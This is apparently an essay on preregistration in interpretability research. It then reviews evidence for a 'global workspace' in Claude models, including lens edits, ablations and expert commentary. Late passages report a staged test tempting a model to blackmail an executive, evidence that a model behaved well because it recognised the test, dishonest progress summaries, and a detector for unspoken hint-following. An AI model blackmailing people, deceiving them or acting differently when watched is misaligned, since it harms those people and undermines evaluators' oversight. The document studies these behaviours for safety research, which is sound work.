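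The correction for multiple comparisons also determines how many shuffles a permutation test needs. Dividing an overall level of 0.05 by 60 layers gives a threshold of 1/1,200, which requires at least 1,199 shuffles. With exactly 1,199, a layer passes only if no shuffle does as well as the real labels. Repeating the whole search inside every shuffle lowers the minimum to 19, though a few hundred give a steadier result.

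Stopping as soon as a result looks good raises the rate of false positives, so the plan has to fix the sample size or use statistics that allow for repeated looks at the data. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers such statistics for interventions. A pilot can also show whether a test fits the budget. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) finds that pilot data predict well enough what budget is needed to certify a claim about a mechanism that the claim and its budget can be registered together. But the share of claims left undecided falls only with the square root of the budget, so halving that share takes four times the budget.

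### Refuted, not established and underpowered

A claim is refuted when the data rule out the effect it predicts, down to the smallest size that counts. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) predicted more holonomy in planes built from two active entries of a sparse autoencoder than in planes with one active and one inactive entry. Holonomy measures how far a pair of directions has turned after being carried around a tiny loop, here in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. Richards set the smallest relevant difference at 25 percent and planned to use 390 texts, enough to detect it with 90 percent power. The prediction was refuted, because the active planes had 26 percent less holonomy, with an interval from 14 to 36 percent less.

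A claim is not established when its evidence fails a control but the data don't rule the claim out. Eftekharizadeh reaches this verdict on the first three models. Their explanations may still depend on the cue through several token positions at once, or through a nonlinear code that these interventions would miss.

A study is underpowered when it would probably have missed an effect that existed. Sion's plan required the verdict "insufficient" if fewer than 180 pairs or 100 families remained after exclusions. The test had 293 pairs from 200 families, so the sample was large enough. The verdict was "not met" because the probe identified the unchosen path in both puzzles of 2.0 percent of pairs, compared with 19.5 percent for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice.

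Later checks showed that the probe could not reliably read labels printed in the prompt, so its failure was weak evidence about unchosen paths. Sion therefore added a positive control to a redesigned task. The new probe first had to identify a state on the chosen path, from twelve candidates, at least 80 percent of the time. It reached only 39.9 percent, so the first result was inconclusive. With more data and another layer it reached 88.6 percent, but on the unchosen path it was right 52.1 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing (p = 0.18). A confirmatory test with 600 new families would have had only about a 35 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, so Sion did not run it.

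To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need to set equivalence bounds in advance, which define how large an effect can be and still count as negligible. If the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds, they can reject any larger effect at the 5 percent level. For example, if a patch and its control both succeed in 12 of 40 runs, the difference is zero, but the interval runs from about −17 to +17 percentage points, which rules out a difference of 20 points but not one of 10. Showing that an effect is negligible often takes more data than detecting one. With bounds of 10 points and a true difference of zero, a study needs about 360 independent prompts per arm to have an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence.

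### A plan for the months claim

The following plan, which nobody has run, illustrates how to test whether a model adds months by moving round a circle. It uses a model for which the answer is not yet known. The rival hypothesis is that the model first computes an ordinary sum, as Llama-3.1-8B appears to do.

| Entry | What the researcher writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model gets from "six months after August" to February by moving round the circle, without computing 14 |
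| Rival | The model computes 14 and then converts it to February |
| Site | Last token, residual stream, at the first layer where patching one month question into another transfers the answer in 90 percent of selection runs |
| Edit | Patch a month question into a plain sum, along directions learned only from plain sums |
| Measure | Share of runs in which the model answers with the month question's ordinary sum, exactly |
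| Null control | Directions learned in the same way from sums with scrambled labels, with edits of equal length |
| Positive control | Patching one plain sum into another must transfer the sum in 80 percent of runs |
| Smallest effect | 30 percentage points more than the null control |
| Sample | The 78 questions that run past December, in five new wordings, for 390 prompts per arm |
| Exclusions | Only runs with invalid numbers; unreadable answers count as failures |
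| Analysis | One 90 percent interval for the difference, from resampling whole months |

Both hypotheses predict that the answer can be transferred between month questions, so the rule for choosing the layer does not favour either. The development, selection and test sets use different wordings, but each needs all twelve months, so the plan tests new wordings and not new months. It uses only questions that run past December because for the others the sum and the month's number are the same. The number of these questions ranges from one for January to twelve for December. With these uneven counts and a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the 390 prompts provide about as much information as 43 independent ones, just enough to compare 60 with 30 percent. If the pilot suggests a higher correlation, more wordings will not help, and the researcher has to accept lower power or look only for a larger effect.

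The plan also fixes the conclusions:

- If the positive control fails, the test is uninformative.
- If the interval lies above zero and the estimate is at least 30 points, the claim is refuted at this site, because the state carries an ordinary sum.
- If the whole interval lies below 30 points, the data rule out the rival's predicted effect. The circle survives but still needs evidence of its own, such as a rotation at this layer that moves the answer by the predicted number of months.
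- Any other result leaves the question open.

The exact-answer rule means that 114 would count as a failure. A researcher who expects such answers can decide to accept them, but has to do so before the test.

### Objections to fixing everything first

Researchers had to explore Llama-3.1-8B before they could single out layer 18. Preregistration allows this kind of exploration, without which a field would discover very little. It only stops researchers from presenting an exploration as a test. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or an afterthought with a rule for interpreting the result written down before the analysis was run. Eftekharizadeh abandoned a first version of the recovered direction during development because a single direction could not represent up to seven options.

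Thresholds are partly arbitrary. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* labelled one gain of 6.4 points "unclear" because its threshold was 8.25, and a slightly lower threshold would have changed the verdict. It is best to base the threshold on something meaningful, such as the effect of changing the cue, and to report the estimate and its interval with the verdict so that readers can apply a different threshold. Setting even an arbitrary threshold before seeing the data offers some protection that setting it afterwards does not.

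Researchers can also game a plan. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), "pre-registered" means that the researchers kept a dated file with a digital fingerprint in their own project records. This requires more trust from outsiders than a plan lodged with a public registry. Even a public date proves less here than in medicine. A drug trial has no results before patients enrol, but anyone can run an open model in secret, see the answer and then register the prediction. It would help if someone else chose the test prompts after registration, or if the test used a model that had not yet been released. Vaccaro's template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. Trying fifteen wordings before settling on one may be legitimate, but readers need to know about the other fourteen. It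 also helps to publish the failures, as Shi and colleagues did by listing the outcome of every preregistered prediction in their comparisons of models.

The most serious objection is that a preregistered test can measure the wrong thing. After the main analysis, Richards found that differences in how the loops stretched and sheared the directions accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in the gap between the two kinds of plane. The result may therefore reflect that distortion and have little to do with meaning. Eftekharizadeh's plan named the wording of the explanation as the primary measure, but the interventions were so weak that the text almost never changed. The conclusions therefore rest on the probabilities of the first word, though the report still lists the wording as the primary measure so that readers can see what happened.

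Preregistration can't correct an assumption that nobody noticed, so some researchers want authors to state their assumptions. Lin and Liu propose that a paper should say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim. It should then explain why the evidence would identify a cause, list the assumptions behind this, test at least one, and describe how the conclusion would change if they were false. They borrow the idea from economics, where authors routinely defend such assumptions. At present, these assumptions are hard to find in papers. In the follow-up on 30 papers, two people judged how fully each paper disclosed its assumptions, and they agreed only 57 percent of the time.

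Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want review to continue after publication. They describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third paper later showed that both were partly right but had used methods that could not be compared. They propose a shared platform for criticisms, failed replications and partial results, from which experts would develop guidelines. The platform would also record which arguments each claim depends on, so that if an argument fails, readers can find the claims that relied on it.

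*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist for companies' reports on whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its questions include whether a report states what would falsify its conclusions and whether the company registered those conditions in advance. The checklist covers tests of what models can do, but the same two questions would fit a report on their hidden states.

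## How did the claim of a global workspace in language models fare?

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that a model keeps a small set of representations that it can report, control and reason with, while most of its processing runs automatically without them. This is a much larger claim than the one about the months, which concerns one property and one calculation. The team tested the workspace claim with lenses, probes, patching and ablation, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

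The idea comes from global workspace theory, an account of the human brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. The team uses only the functional side of the theory and takes no position on whether models experience anything. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the five properties they looked for:

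- The model can put the contents of the workspace into words when asked.
- It can bring a concept into the workspace, or keep it out, on request.
- The unspoken steps of its reasoning pass through the workspace.
- One representation there can serve many different tasks.
- Routine processing does not depend on it.

The team selected representations because the model could report them, which is the first property, and then tested them for the other four. Success on the first is therefore weak evidence for the claim. The other four tests are more informative, because a representation that the model can report might well have lacked those properties.

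Invited experts responded in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems. Neel Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

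### Selecting representations for report

At every layer, the Jacobian lens gives each vocabulary item a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that item. There are more of these directions than entries in a hidden state, so unrestricted sums of them could reproduce any hidden state. The team therefore allows sums of only a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights, and calls the set of these sums the J-space.

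In the layers where the lens gives readable words, about 25 directions were typically active at once. They explained at most 10 percent of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would. Global workspace theory predicts a small workspace but sets no upper limit on this share, so only an extreme result would have counted against it. The figure may also understate the workspace's share because, as Butlin and his co-authors point out, the lens covers only concepts with one-token names.

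When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens ranked "Soccer" first just before the model gave that answer. To test whether the J-space only mirrored a choice made elsewhere in the model, they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" in the hidden states and changed nothing else. The model then answered "Rugby". They also added a concept such as "lightning" to the hidden states while the model read a question about whether someone had planted a thought in it. The model named the concept in most trials.

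These edits rule out the scoreboard explanation, but the team had used the lens to select directions that make the model say particular words. For a less one-sided test, the team computed a vector for each concept without the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space held only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping along it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for an equally large swap along the remainder.

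### Editing an unspoken step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The team repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time with a random replacement from the same category. The model's top answer matched the replacement in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

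This result could have gone against the claim, because the lens selects the direction for "ant" for making the model say "ant", which doesn't guarantee that it will also make the model say "6". However, the vectors for "ant" and "6" might overlap, so that swapping in one also adds some of the other. If so, swapping the intermediate step and swapping the answer directly should start to work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap started to work earlier, by a median of about 17 percent.

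The researchers also tested whether changing a representation of the spider outside the J-space would work just as well. For each intermediate, they built a difference-of-means probe from other prompts and split it, as before, into a J-space part and a remainder. On 90 questions, swapping only the J-space part produced the predicted answer 61 percent of the time, although that part held just 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance. Swapping the remainder produced it 28 percent of the time, but only 6 percent when the researchers held the J-space part at its normal value during the swap. The remainder therefore seems to work mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

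The result of the control for overlapping vectors did not replicate on another model. Nanda ran two-step questions on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and found that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. He suspects that his questions were too easy. "France" and "Paris" may share a general French component, so the model would only have to add "capital city" and there would be no separate second step. That is plausible, but overlapping vectors have still been ruled out as an explanation only for Claude, not for Qwen.

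The lens also showed the steps of a longer calculation in order. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", its readout in Opus 4.5 went from 21 to 42 in later layers and finally to 49. Patching confirmed that each number affected the answer at the depth where the lens showed it. Nanda considers this some of the best evidence in the paper, but his attempt to reproduce the arithmetic results on Qwen failed. He says his team may have made a mistake or the model may be too weak.

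### One representation for many tasks

When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in a single edit, Sonnet 4.5 gave China's capital, language and continent. If the model stored a separate copy of a country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one of these answers. The full test used countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The model's top answer matched the swapped-in concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit.

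The swap's success rate varied widely by category. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number words. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, with months doing better. The failure with number words means that this lens might also miss a 14 in month questions. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them do not line up with the lens's directions for number words.

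Swaps worked best where the original concept was already strongly present in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that many of the failures occurred because the lens is restricted to single tokens. They may be right, but if they can attribute any failure to the lens, no failure can count as evidence against the claim.

### Holding a concept while copying text

To test control, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first in a range of layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". They counted a trial as a success if the target ranked first at any layer on any copied token. This gave the target many opportunities to rank first by chance, but it almost never did without a prompt about it.

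A rival explanation is priming, in which the words in the prompt activate the concept whether or not the model follows an instruction. Results in the team's own appendix largely support this explanation. Mentioning the concept activated it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference compared with a mention. Only calling the concept irrelevant to the task clearly reduced its activation below the level produced by a mention, and this happened in all the models tested. The evidence that models can control the activation therefore comes mostly from this one kind of instruction.

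A separate experiment tested what such instructions change. The researchers showed the model a JavaScript program and told it to imagine it was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but the output of a probe for real Python code, with the probe's J-space part removed, hardly changed. Across four such properties, the instruction shifted the outputs of these probes by at most about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property shifted them by three to six. So the instruction acted mainly on the J-space, and the model had not simply re-encoded the program as Python.

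### Which tasks need the J-space?

The team then suppressed the J-space by erasing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, across a band of layers. They left out directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so as not to block the answer itself. Even the heaviest suppression had almost no effect on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification, judging grammar or finding answers in a passage. But scores on two-step questions fell to near zero, and scores on trivia questions, summaries, translations and sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

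The intact tasks make general damage an unlikely explanation, but the model may have done worse on the rest of the fourteen tasks because they require it to produce its own words. In the intact tasks, it mostly picks from a few options or copies from a passage. The directions were selected for making a model say words, so they might matter more when it has to produce its own, whether or not the task involves reasoning. Two results count against this explanation. The model still continued ordinary text fluently, and it did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once.

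More seriously, the team cannot tell in advance which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest one could define a task as automatic if the model can do it without the J-space. Under that definition, no ablation could contradict the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space.

More informative tests keep the text and the edit the same and change only the question. In one, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages. However, the edit covered only the question, so the model could have picked up Spanish from the unedited passage.

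In a test with line lengths, the researchers edited the hidden states at every position so that any number in the forties became one in the sixties. When they asked for the length of a line, the answer changed from 46 to 65, and when they asked for the first letter of that number, it changed from F to S. When the model only had to continue the text, it broke the line in the same place as before, and the lens showed no numbers. This fits the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts along a twisting curve. A model can hold a count in a form it uses for line breaks and put it into the J-space only when a question requires it. If the edit had also moved the line break, that would have been strong evidence against selectivity.

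### Tests borrowed from brain research

Dehaene and Naccache exchanged drafts with the team in May and June 2026. They call the work a landmark, though they are judging evidence for their own theory. At first they mainly objected that the paper did not demonstrate ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing switch by which information enters the workspace in the brain. They proposed presenting a stimulus at graded strengths, and later drafts included a similar experiment.

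The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it jumped to one country or the other. This matched the prediction, but the part of the hidden state outside the J-space made a similar jump, slightly later and less sharply. Gupta and colleagues saw similar jumps between weekdays, so such jumps may be common in transformers and need not mark entry into a workspace.

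An experiment on avoidance is harder to explain away. The model read a sentence that implied a concept, such as France in a sentence about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one. Erasing the direction for "France" in the later J-space layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Erasing it in the earlier J-space layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid the word. This could not have happened if the direction only pushed the model towards saying "France". Erasing a different concept from the same category had a significantly smaller effect.

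Dehaene and Naccache also stress that a transformer passes each token through its layers once, without the loops that sustain the human workspace between brain regions. They add that the successive layers, and the model's reading of its own output, may partly make up for this.

### A prediction about training

If a model's unspoken reasoning uses words it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it acts when it isn't interrupted. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took partial transcripts of Haiku 4.5 working, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it only on answers that drew on ethical principles. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to summarise its progress. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1.

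Erasing 176 lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score again, to 0.22, without affecting the untrained model. In a second test, training lowered a deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and erasing such directions raised it to 0.23. The erasure also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the reversal may be a general effect of erasing directions. Nanda regards the experiment as weak support for the workspace claim in particular, because other theories could have suggested the same training. His objection applies to the improved behaviour, but the erasure results tie the improvement more closely to the J-space.

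### Reproduction on an open model

Nanda and two junior researchers received an early draft and built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. Instructions to concentrate on something worked moderately well. The layers formed blocks similar to Claude's but less distinct. The lens also found intermediate steps in multilingual questions, and editing those steps changed the answers.

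The rhyming result did not reproduce. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the planned rhyme word "fight" for "light" had also changed the word before it, from "coming" to "morning". Scores on a word-association task looked poor, but Nanda counts it as a success because his dataset accepted only one correct word and related words ranked high. He made that judgement after seeing the scores.

Nanda still accepts that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results. He had expected one, because a model that calculates in several steps before producing a token has to keep them somewhere in the residual stream. This argument makes the basic claim more credible but less surprising, and it does not require a workspace with all five properties.

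Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them. One of Anthropic's safety tests illustrates the difficulty. In a staged scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, Sonnet 4.5 never did so in 180 runs. After the team erased directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it tried in 13. The team concludes that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda points out that the edit may only have stopped the model from writing such words in its reasoning, which would itself affect what it did next.

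A commenter on an online copy of Nanda's review reported a preregistered test of the lens as a detector. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that sometimes followed hints without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data and a word-count classifier scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the margin the commenter had set. On control data with nothing to detect, the lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls this chance, but if the scores are AUROCs, chance is 0.5 and the interval lies just above it. A single forum comment about one small model is weak evidence. It also concerns only the lens's value as a detector, since a workspace could exist even if this lens read it poorly.

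### A set, a stream or a workspace?

Butlin and his co-authors distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and they consider the evidence for it strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms governing what enters it and what effects its contents have. They see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest claim is that the stream, like the workspace in global workspace theory, sends the same information to a set of separate specialised modules. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of such modules.

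One argument for a stream is that J-space directions have unusually wide effects inside the model. In the middle layers, MLP blocks amplified them up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. But the lens selects directions that have large effects on later output, so Butlin and his co-authors would expect wide effects even if each direction worked through its own mechanism.

Evidence from attention heads partly avoids this objection. The team selected the 1 percent of heads in the J-space layers that copied lens directions most strongly and faithfully from one token to another. With these heads switched off, the model reported a planted concept 9 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. Switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate. But the team selected heads by their average scores, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. Heads that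 carried nearly all of it with little distortion would be stronger evidence. The team also has not yet explained how representations enter the J-space. An explanation would help show whether they share a route or arrive by many separate ones.
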